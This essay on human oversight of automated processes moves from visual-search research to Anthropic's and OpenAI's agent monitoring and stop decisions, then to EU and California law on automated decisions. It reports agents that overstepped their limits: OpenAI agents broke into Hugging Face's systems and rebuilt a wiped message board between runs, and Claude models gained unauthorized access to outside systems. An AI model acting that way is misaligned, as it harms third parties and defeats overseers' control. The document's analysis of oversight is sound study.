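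The remedy for falling attention with the best evidence is to plant extra targets so that targets are less rare. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had students look for a letter T among Ls that were upright, sideways or upside down. One display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays, all with a T, and showed the students afterwards where it had been, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

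Becker and colleagues then asked people to look for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were Ts, people found more Ts but no more Os. In a further experiment that tracked where people looked, planting raised the share of targets found from 68.0 to 75.6 per cent without making people look at more of the display. It drew their eyes towards shapes like those planted most often. So a company that plants only invoices with changed bank details should expect its manager to get better at spotting those, but possibly not at spotting other problems.

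The benefit seems to come from making people believe that targets are more common. A company that plants forgeries to measure the manager's catch rate therefore also raises it, so the result doesn't show what the rate would be without planting. The sensible response is to keep planting them, as airports do. Airport screening software projects images of guns and explosives into real luggage and tells the screener at once when she has spotted one. In a payments department, this may use up too many of the manager's checks, because Becker and colleagues planted targets in at least one display in every six, and the manager opens only 20 payments a week.

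The feedback the manager gets on her decisions also matters. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets were rare, people who were told after every trial whether they had been right became even more reluctant to report one. Most of that feedback confirmed that there had been no target. So the company should probably give her feedback on the planted forgeries but not on each good payment she lets through.

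Other remedies have mostly disappointed. Becker and colleagues report that neither making people wait before answering nor showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at eliminated the effect. Having two people search helped in some experiments but not in others. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven remedies Wolfe and others tried, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Unlike the planted Ts, those bursts also increased false alarms. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that larger rewards for rare targets improved detection, but that rarity had a stronger effect than reward. Trying harder doesn't seem to be enough either, as Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* argues that people have little voluntary control over how they respond to rarity.

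Becker and colleagues describe an experiment in which the effect vanished when people only had to pick the item that looked most like a target, without saying whether a target was there. An airport can't use this method, because every bag would have a most suspicious item, but it might suit a payments department. The manager could pick the three most suspicious payments each day and have someone phone the suppliers. She shouldn't decide for herself whether the three are forged, since the effect returned when people had to make that second judgment.

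### Rotation

Rotation means that several people take turns as overseer. None of the experiments described here tested it, so the case for it depends on what seems to cause the misses. If the main cause is wandering thoughts, shorter shifts should help, and Becker and colleagues suggest using planted cases to tell when a searcher needs a break. If the cause is a raised threshold, a new overseer will encounter just as few forgeries as the last one and will soon raise her threshold too.

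Rotation could do more to maintain skill if the overseers spend the rest of their time on work that uses it. A clerk who handles the invoices that the agents can't match, and watches the payments one week in four, gets practice that a full-time overseer doesn't. But under rotation, nobody watches for long enough to notice that this month's payments differ from last spring's.

### From images to invoices

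From these findings, a company can infer which way the manager's catch rate is likely to move, but very little about how far. The endoscopists and the students were looking for something visible and usually had seconds or minutes to find it, whereas the manager has 24 hours and can ring the supplier. Caruso and colleagues list habitual button-pressing among the things that affect the rare-target effect, and she is less likely to press a button out of habit than someone on their three-hundredth display. However, *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people also missed the rarer of two targets more often when they searched continuously, which is closer to watching a process than judging separate pictures is.

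Targets are also much more common in the laboratory than forgeries are in a good payments department. Most of the experiments that Caruso and colleagues collected showed a target in 2 to 5 per cent of displays, and few went below 1 per cent. Their results can't simply be extrapolated to one forgery in 20,000 payments.

In some tasks the effect reverses. When people sort things into categories without feedback on their accuracy, they may widen a category as its members become rare. A manager who never sees a forgery and gets no feedback might therefore start to query harmless oddities. Caruso and colleagues found that this reversal doesn't reliably appear in visual search, but reading invoices arguably involves both searching and categorizing.

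Neither kind of research tests whether people notice something like the agents' slow drift towards a single steel supplier, so the results don't indicate how well the manager would do. The endoscopists looked for a growth on a screen and the students looked for a T in a display, but the drift isn't visible in any single payment. To find out whether she would notice it, the company would have to plant a year of slightly skewed orders.

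## AI agents at Anthropic and OpenAI: using the stop and paying for it

The manufacturer and its finance manager are invented, but AI companies already run processes of this kind, and in 2026 OpenAI had to stop some of its own agents. Most of the evidence about whether and how people use a working stop comes from the companies that control it.

### A shop that people could have closed

For about a month in the spring of 2025, Anthropic let its AI model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a firm that tests AI systems. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, through the office chat system. People from Andon Labs filled the shelves, and Claude wasn't told that they were also its wholesalers. They could have blocked any order by not delivering it.

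Judging by the account Anthropic published that June, they mostly didn't intervene when Claude made mistakes running the shop. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them. After one employee questioned offering a staff discount when almost every customer was on the staff, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days. At the end of March, it began to claim that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blazer. It returned to normal the next day, after deciding that the episode had been an April Fool's joke. Anthropic couldn't fully explain how the episode had started or ended.

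The shop lost only a few hundred dollars. Not using the stop was reasonable, because the mistakes were cheap and the shop was set up to reveal them.

In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase, which used newer models and added an AI chief executive to supervise the shopkeeper. The chief executive refused more than a hundred of the shopkeeper's requests to be lenient with customers, but approved about eight times as many. Both agents also supported a contract fixing the price of onions for later delivery, until an employee who was not assigned to oversee them pointed out that American law has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

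### Thirty thousand agents and fifty cases a week

Anthropic's own research is a much larger AI-run process. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic released in September 2026, proposes figures that AI companies could publish about how much work their agents do and how well people oversee them. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

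Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The term comes from a scale by the research organization Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to AI working without any human. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a job from start to finish with only a general instruction and a person supervising, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. On more than 90 per cent of the work, Claude either leads or does large parts of the task under close human direction.

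Anthropic estimated these shares by having its own models rate work from internal records such as chat messages. It also stressed that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. But the definition of "leads" requires only that a human supervises. A researcher who checks every intermediate result and one who glances at the final chart could both count as supervising, so the 26 per cent is roughly the share of work in which somebody has the finance manager's job, whether or not they do it well.

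Software screens every action before the agents take it. In August it checked more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000, or about one in 47,000. A second system reads the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a person each week, or about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes a review that only records a rejection from a gate that can change what the system executes. Anthropic's first monitor is a gate, but software operates it. People become involved after the second system, when the action they are reading about has already happened. They can still stop that agent from doing more and change the rules that the gate applies. How much control this gives them depends on what they do with the 50 cases. They would be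 steering the process if ten of the cases led to a new rule each week, but if all 50 ended with a note in a file, only software would be overseeing the agents.

Like the manager's clean record, the low rate of blocked decisions is inconclusive. The agents may rarely try anything harmful, or the monitor may miss most of what they try. Anthropic could find out which by planting harmful actions to see whether the monitor blocks them, as the manufacturer can with forged invoices.

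### From approving steps to interrupting

When Anthropic collected data on its coding agent, Claude Code, between late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked users to approve each action by default. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

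Experienced users also interrupted more. People with around ten sessions interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. A turn is the stretch of work between a user message and the next stop. Anthropic takes the higher rate as a sign that experienced users were still monitoring the agent, and argues that effective oversight means being in a position to intervene when it matters, without approving every action. This is close to Frankfurt's account of the coasting driver, except that these users do sometimes intervene.

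The news site The Decoder read the same numbers less generously, concluding that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Both readings are fair, since the rate nearly doubled but experienced users still left 91 per cent of turns alone. Experienced users probably also attempt harder tasks that need more correction, which may explain part of the rise.

People's reasons for interrupting matter more than the rate. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions into groups. In the largest, at 32 per cent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In another 17 per cent, users found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. In smaller groups, users had enough help to go on alone, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Most of these interruptions steered the work, and few resembled a veto on something harmful. Unlike the finance manager, these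 users can redirect the work as well as stop it. Steering also gives them practice at intervening, so they would already be familiar with the control if they had to stop the work in an emergency.

Interruptions can also fall as people gain experience. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks, as judged by Claude itself, doubled. The staff may have stepped in less because Claude needed less help. They may also have been watching less closely, though the rising success rate makes this less likely to be the only reason.

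People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, people were involved in 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67 per cent on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude, which classified the actions, sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none. In Claude Code, Claude partly compensated by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when Claude detects that it is unsure, but when it is confident and wrong, catching the error depends on the user.

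Most of this evidence comes from software, where a user can run the program to see whether it works. A purchasing department has no such test for whether a steel order was wise. Anthropic notes that the shift may be slower, or look different, where checking the agent's work takes as much expertise as doing it.

### Giving the approvals to software

In August 2026 Anthropic stopped asking most Claude Code users for approval by default. A classifier, software that sorts actions into safe and risky, now checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. Users approved 97 per cent of the requests they saw, which suggests many were clicking by reflex, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off.

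The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it, while the classifier blocked 937 (89 per cent) of the same commands. About 17 per cent of testers who had seen few requests refused the command, compared with about 5 per cent of those who had seen 50 or more.

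In the same figures, the classifier would have missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only 6 of those, about 5 per cent. Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the classifier alone. If a person's share of the control is the protection that would be lost without them, the testers' share was close to nothing.

Anthropic sells the product, and its testers worked in an artificial environment on code that wasn't theirs. People may be more careful with their own company's files. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't clearly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This agrees with the experiment, but people chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

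Users rejected only 3 per cent of requests for a single action but 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented. Plans raise questions users have opinions about, such as which part of the program to change, while requests to run one command mostly don't. It seems sensible for people to review plans and for software to check the steps, in line with Baum and colleagues' recommendation to move oversight to before an agent starts. People would then rely on the classifier to catch a dangerous step in a good plan. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

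In a 22 October update, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, which people use for much besides coding. Users will still have a stop button, but fewer of them will have practised refusing an action.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI had to use its stop after agents in its internal tests went beyond the limits it had set and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated in August and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. The dates show how slowly the people in charge caught up:

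| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's engineers see some unauthorized activity by agents |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces it to its own agents and moves to contain them |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest planned training run, which it had kept on hold |
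| 20 September | An agent in training exceeds its limits; OpenAI stops that run |
| By 25 September | OpenAI announces a much wider pause for its most capable models |
| 28 September | Press reports that it has shelved a model planned for October |

The stop on 20 July came a week after the attack ended, so it prevented none of it. The signs in May are more troubling. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) draws on a brief by the United Nations' scientific panel on AI, in which the panel says the engineers didn't understand the wider significance of what they had seen until an audit in July. In terms of the five steps to a cancelled payment, somebody had opened the right item but failed to recognize it, and no stop button could have made up for that.

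Hugging Face announced that somebody had attacked it, and four days later OpenAI learned that the attacker was its own process. The announcement was a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, and it worked because the victim noticed the harm and had good reason to report it. If the agents had damaged only OpenAI's own test results, outsiders would have had nothing to report, and the discovery might have taken longer. OpenAI's disclosure then prompted Anthropic to search about 141,000 records of its own tests. Anthropic found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems.

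Stopping the agents also didn't permanently end their exchange of messages between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate. OpenAI wiped their message board and rebuilt the service behind it, but the agents built a new board within days of the tests restarting. Unlike a cancelled payment, a stopped process can resume what it was doing if it restarts with the same dispositions, so the people in charge also have to change the process before they restart it.

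OpenAI moved faster in September. It stopped the affected training run and, within about five days, announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India reported that the incident of 20 September had triggered the pause, while the Associated Press tied it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests.

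The clearest loss from these stops was time. The August pause halted one kind of training for two weeks and delayed OpenAI's largest run, and the company lost a product launch because of the September decisions. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, notes that OpenAI described the earlier pause in a post about its progress towards automating research. The agents it had to stop were part of the programme it was relying on to move faster.

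### Why dependence makes a stop late

The more an organization depends on a process, the more it loses by halting it. Anthropic's study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions found that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code as they did between 2021 and 2025. If they went back to working as they did then, they would lose seven-eighths of their output in a week without agents. Lines of code are a poor measure of value, but even half that loss would be hard to accept when the only reason to stop is a suspicion.

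Human review of code is now the bottleneck at Anthropic, The Decoder reported. Business customers who use auto mode submit about 25 per cent more finished changes, so bringing back manual approval would slow a company down as well as annoy its programmers. Using a stop can therefore become more disruptive even if nobody decides to give it up.

A manager may let a forgery through, as with the €8,000 invoice, once stopping it costs more than the forgery would. Dependence on the agents also makes her slower to act when she only suspects that something is wrong. Suppose that halting the payment agents for a day costs the manufacturer €20,000, and that a large fraud would cost €1 million unless she halts them. Halting is worthwhile if the probability of fraud is above the cost of halting divided by the cost of the fraud, which here is 2 per cent. If, three years later, the clerks who could pay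 invoices by hand have left and a day's halt costs €300,000, the probability has to be above 30 per cent.

If she starts out thinking there is a 1 per cent chance of fraud, and each odd sign, such as an unfamiliar account number, triples the odds, one sign takes her to about 3 per cent. In the first year, that is enough for her to halt the agents. Three years later, she waits for a fourth sign, which takes her from 21 to 45 per cent. If the signs come a month apart, the company's dependence on the agents has delayed the halt by three months. Her eyesight, judgment and authority may be unchanged. Dependence therefore differs from the loss of attention that researchers found in endoscopists and people doing visual searches, and training her won't fix it.

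The example fits only part of what happened at OpenAI. According to the panel, the engineers in May let the agents continue because they didn't understand what they were seeing, not because they had weighed what they would lose by halting. Concern about those losses may have had more to do with the pauses. OpenAI first paused the training aimed at deployment, and widened the pause only when agents exceeded their limits again.

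Competition adds to what a company could lose by pausing. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a company that pauses while its rivals continue could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and leave the world no safer. They also point to the money behind the companies. The Information, a news site, estimates that Anthropic made agreements for computing power worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. Many of these commitments run for years, so the company would still have to pay for its computers if it paused training.

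But OpenAI did pause alone, twice, while its rivals kept working. The most likely reason is that the attack had made continuing look riskier. Before July, continuing seemed to have no downside. Afterwards, another incident might have brought lawsuits, regulation and the loss of customers, which would have been worse than a two-week pause. Harm makes a veto easier to use, much as the new majorities in Congress found it easier to cancel rules once they had allies.

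This suggests making stops smaller, so that overseers can use them with less disruption before any harm occurs. An overseer whose only option is to stop everything will mostly not use it. Halting one training run disrupts less than halting them all, and holding payments to new suppliers disrupts less than holding every payment. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the cord on Toyota's assembly lines that lets any worker stop production without fear of punishment. They also observe that bank supervisors use their mildest powers a thousand times for every use of the strongest.

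### Alive, or only after harm

OpenAI's pauses show that its veto had practical force and that a leading AI company was willing to stop its own agents. The company halted valuable work more than once, at some loss to itself. The September stops came faster and went further than those in the summer.

These cases are much weaker evidence that the veto protects anyone beforehand. The July stop came after the attack, and the pauses in August and September followed incidents. The shelved release is the best case for the veto because tests revealed the problem before the public had the model, so stopping it was like cancelling a payment within the 24 hours. But OpenAI made that decision in the same weeks as several embarrassing disclosures, when shelving a model was easier to justify than it would have been a year earlier. It is unclear whether the company would have done the same in a quiet year.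 A late veto is still useful because it limits the next harm, but a person who can only halt things afterwards has what Manheim and Homewood call oversight, not control.

Rosenbacke and colleagues set a similar standard. They say control means that identifiable people can detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and intervene while this can still change the outcome, and that these people answer for failing to do so. They distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from the institution's ability to decide to stop it. OpenAI had the technical ability throughout, but in May it lacked the information it needed to make the decision.

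They also write that a stop authority nobody has used or tested is "a claim, not a fact", and ask companies to publish tests of their stops or admit that there have been none. This is a good rule for an unused veto because companies can meet it without a real emergency. A test under outside observation counts, and so does an honest "we have not yet stopped anything". OpenAI can now point to actual stops. But they don't judge companies by the number of stops, since frequent stops may mean alert supervisors or a badly designed process. They would rather know how many decisions changed after a challenge. At Anthropic, that would mean publishing what became of the 50 cases a week.

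Their example of a veto left unused for too long comes from FINMA, Switzerland's financial regulator. FINMA had worried about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest. In 2023 the bank collapsed over a weekend.

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every important decision have a named owner, that an independent supervisor inside each company be able to halt certain actions, and that companies publish how long each new system took to build and how long it took to check. The supervisor would have more power than the outside evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit, who can look and publish but can't stop anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that no theory establishes that their measures will work. Their argument about competition also counts against the supervisor, since a company has little reason to sign a contract that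 lets an outsider halt it while its rivals carry on. To begin with, they ask only for publication, which a company can do alone. Publication would have helped less in May 2026, when the people who had the information didn't know what it meant.

About two months passed between the first signs of that failure and the audit that explained them. Anthropic is now developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), which cites an assessment by the nonprofit METR. If understanding a warning sign takes as long as before, twice as much development will have happened by the time somebody understands it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a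 co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details would help other companies go faster.

Anthropic has since raised an alarm before any harm occurred. On 10 November it told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy, which concerns AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI improves. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as saying it based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress, not on what it had observed in current models. According to a document about its newest model from the day before, that model had not met the threshold, though this was somewhat uncertain. A company that acts on forecasts can stop earlier than one that waits for an incident, but it has a weaker case to put to its investors and staff, because nothing has yet gone wrong,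 and C/H is no lower than before.

One of Rosenbacke and colleagues' smaller ideas would stop agents without anyone having to make that case. They want every AI agent to have a named owner, a one-line purpose and an expiry date, after which it stops unless somebody renews it. If the manufacturer adopted this, its payment agents, which now run until someone stops them, would halt on 31 December unless the finance manager renewed them for another year. She would still have to weigh the consequences of a halt, though, and might come to sign renewals as readily as Claude Code's users clicked "approve".

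## Credit scores and dismissed drivers: when courts count a human as involved

When someone is refused a loan or loses a job because of a computer's output, the company often says that an employee made the final decision. European courts have had to decide whether that was true. The employees in these cases could have overruled the software but didn't, so their position was similar to the finance manager's.

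### The rule on decisions made by software alone

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

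The three exceptions allow software to decide alone if a contract with the person makes this necessary, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include its own suitable safeguards.

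Article 22 therefore doesn't apply if a person takes a real part in making the decision. If software decides alone under an exception, a person must be available to reconsider the decision afterwards, but this safeguard doesn't make it a human decision. This rule counts against the claim that an unused veto makes the overseer the decision-maker.

Article 22 protects individuals, so a steel company couldn't use it to complain about an unpaid invoice. But if the manufacturer's agents stopped ordering from a self-employed electrician who earned most of her living from those orders, she might have a case. The manufacturer would then have to show what part the finance manager played in the decision.

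### The score that settled the loan

The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known by the name of the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. A lender refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase some she thought was wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

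The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court in Wiesbaden. The judges there asked the Court of Justice whether producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The Court of Justice held that SCHUFA's credit score is itself a decision. It interpreted "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a probability, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. The remaining condition was a significant effect on the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low, so the Court of Justice concluded that the score plays a determining role and meets this condition.

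The court also worried that companies could get around Article 22 if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would then owe OQ no explanation of the score, and the bank couldn't give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The Court didn't ask whether a bank employee had the authority to lend to someone with a low score. Some employees presumably did, since "almost all cases" leaves room for exceptions, but the Court still counted the score as the decision.

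A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for constitutional law, points out that the holding depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved. A lender that treats the score as one consideration among several could therefore get a different ruling. Frequent agreement with the score wouldn't prove much by itself, because a loan officer who studies every application might still agree with it nineteen times out of twenty.

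This kind of scoring by SCHUFA is therefore unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies, and the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one.

### Two employees in Kraków

Four Uber drivers went to court after the company closed their accounts for alleged fraud. *Uber judgment*, by the Serbian law firm BDK Advokati, gives Uber's account of the process. Software looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and two members of the company's risk team then decided whether to confirm it. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's information before confirming a fraud. Both employees had to agree, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The district court accepted this account and found meaningful human intervention.

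On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed about three of the four drivers. Uber hadn't explained how its staff had influenced the outcome, and nothing showed that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. The court had no examples or figures for cases in which Uber's risk team had talked to a blocked driver and decided on that basis whether to close the account. It concluded that Uber hadn't shown that the staff's role was much more than "a purely symbolic act".

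The district court was satisfied with Uber's description of a procedure in which two people had the authority to save a driver's account, but the appeal court wanted evidence that those people had used their judgment.

The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which made real human involvement plausible enough for the court. The staff hadn't overruled the software in his case either, but they only had to have looked into the matter to count as involved. By that standard, a manager who has never cancelled a payment could also count as involved if they had looked into the payments. The standard isn't demanding, though, since an interview doesn't show that the interviewer was willing to change their mind.

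No Ola driver was contesting a dismissal, although the drivers' cases against Ola, another ride-hailing company, are often described together with Uber's. Three Ola drivers and six Uber drivers were asking for their data, according to TaxiPoint. WageIndicator reports that the Ola drivers wanted to know about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how the company allocated journeys.

Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, welcomes the court's demand that companies explain which factors they used and roughly how much each one weighed. He objects that the court gave the right to this explanation only to people affected by solely automated decisions, because software can also play a crucial part in a decision that a human makes. He prefers the position of the Austrian data protection authority, which granted a request for such an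 explanation in 2020 although a human had been involved.

His objection is strong because the court's reading gives companies a reason to add a human. The driver Uber interviewed was the only one of the four who didn't win the right to an explanation of the automated decision. A company can therefore avoid the duty to explain its software by adding just enough human review to fall outside Article 22.

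Uber was slow to comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Eurofound, *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*, 2023).

### What regulators have added since

In March 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published a draft guide to what counts as meaningful human intervention. Under the draft, the assessor must have real authority to overrule the software and must use it when there is good reason to, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025) reports that the final version of July 2025 requires assessors to consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm leaves out, which a reviewer who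 sees only the software's inputs could hardly do.

PPC Land's *Dutch regulator publishes responses on human oversight in AI decision making* reports that organizations commenting on the draft guide said some algorithms are virtually impossible to follow and asked whether the guide would be binding. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group, argued for a strict reading in which a person's mere presence isn't enough.

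In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber about €825 million. It found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's systems had suspended drivers suspected of fraud and had suspended or permanently removed drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL, the French regulator that received the original complaint, refers in its statement *Automated decisions* (2026) to the "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

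Uber is appealing the fine. It told Reuters that it had never automated permanent removals, that suspensions were usually brief and that drivers could dispute them (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). If the regulator's facts are right, this is an easier case than the one in 2023, because nobody looked at the decisions. The regulator also said that a human should have looked at them first, which suggests that a chance to complain later doesn't make up for skipping that step.

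PPC Land lists several other disputes involving Article 22: an Austrian decision of September 2025 against automated credit scoring, a German order of November 2025 requiring SCHUFA to explain individual scores, and a Berlin ruling of August 2026 against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

In the Dutch class action *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), the claimants argue that Uber also breaks the rule when its software sets the pay for each journey and chooses which driver gets it. Each journey matters little to a driver, but together they make up the driver's income. If the claim succeeds, a company could need human involvement in a stream of small decisions, much like the manufacturer's payments, even though no one can plausibly review each one.

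In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a set of conditions under which automated decisions are allowed. PPC Land reports that under this text, a company could let software decide alone even if a human could have made the decision.

### California requires corroboration

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed the No Robo Bosses Act, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss somebody. If it relies *primarily* on one, a human must corroborate the decision, using the system's data or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for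 the decision.

An employer that relies primarily on the software can't use its output until somebody has confirmed it, so this isn't a veto. An employer whose reviewer never opens the file would break the law, and couldn't defend itself by showing that the reviewer had never objected.

The Act has weak points, however. It doesn't define "primarily relies", so employers may argue that their software was only one influence among several. The reviewer may also use the same data as the software, and if that data is wrong, both will make the same mistake. Asking the reviewer to corroborate a decision also encourages them to look for supporting evidence rather than errors.

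The Act is also narrower than a bill that the governor vetoed in 2025. That bill covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions, as well as independent contractors, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* (2026). ITPro's *California bans firing by ‘robo boss’* (2026) notes that the protections for gig workers were among the provisions dropped. The Act would probably not help drivers whom a ride-hailing company treats as contractors.

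### What Article 14 of the AI Act demands

The EU's AI Act approaches the human from the other direction. Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include those that assess people's creditworthiness or help employers decide on dismissals. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight has to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of it must be able to:

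- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

The Act requires an actual check in one case. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the user normally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The rest of Article 14 lists what overseers must be able to do. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

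These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

### The finance manager under both tests

Under Article 22, courts look at what the human did in the contested decision, while an inspector under Article 14 would look at what the human can do with the system in general. Like the Amsterdam appeal court, the critics who compare the unused veto with Black's idle presence want evidence that the overseer played a part in what happened. The view that readiness is control is closer to Article 14.

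Neither comparison is exact. The critics think an overseer who never intervened played no part, but the interviewed driver's case suggests that investigating and then agreeing with the software is enough to count as involvement. Frankfurt's driver is prepared to brake, while a system can meet Article 14 even if the manager overseeing it has privately decided never to intervene.

The manufacturer's payment agents probably aren't a high-risk system, because paying invoices isn't on the Act's list. Still, both tests can be applied to the agents' decision to drop the electrician:

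| What the manager did | Human involvement under Article 22 | Abilities under Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Never opened the decision, but could have reversed it | No | Possibly enough |
| Read the agents' reliability score and followed it, as always | Probably not | Possibly enough |
| Phoned the electrician, considered her answer and let the decision stand | Probably yes | Possibly enough |
| Did the same, but had no power to reverse it | No | No |

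The answers in the right-hand column are only "possibly" because Article 14 requires more than a cancel button. The manager must also understand the agents and be able to monitor them, which is doubtful if nobody has taught her how they make decisions and she can open only 20 of 400 payments a week. But Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, so an overseer who would stop 15 per cent of bad decisions and one who would stop 90 per cent might both comply.

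Article 22 has the opposite weakness, because it tests whether a human took part in the decision but not whether they decided well. If the manager spends an hour on the electrician's case and reaches the wrong conclusion, a human has still taken part and the electrician is no better off.

### Empty clicks

A rule that requires people to take part in decisions may lead them to approve without thinking. Claude Code's users approved nearly every request, many probably by reflex. A company worried about Article 22 could give an employee thirty seconds to click "confirm" on each decision. It would then have a human approval on record for every dismissal, but perhaps less real oversight than before, because the employee would be too busy clicking to notice a pattern.

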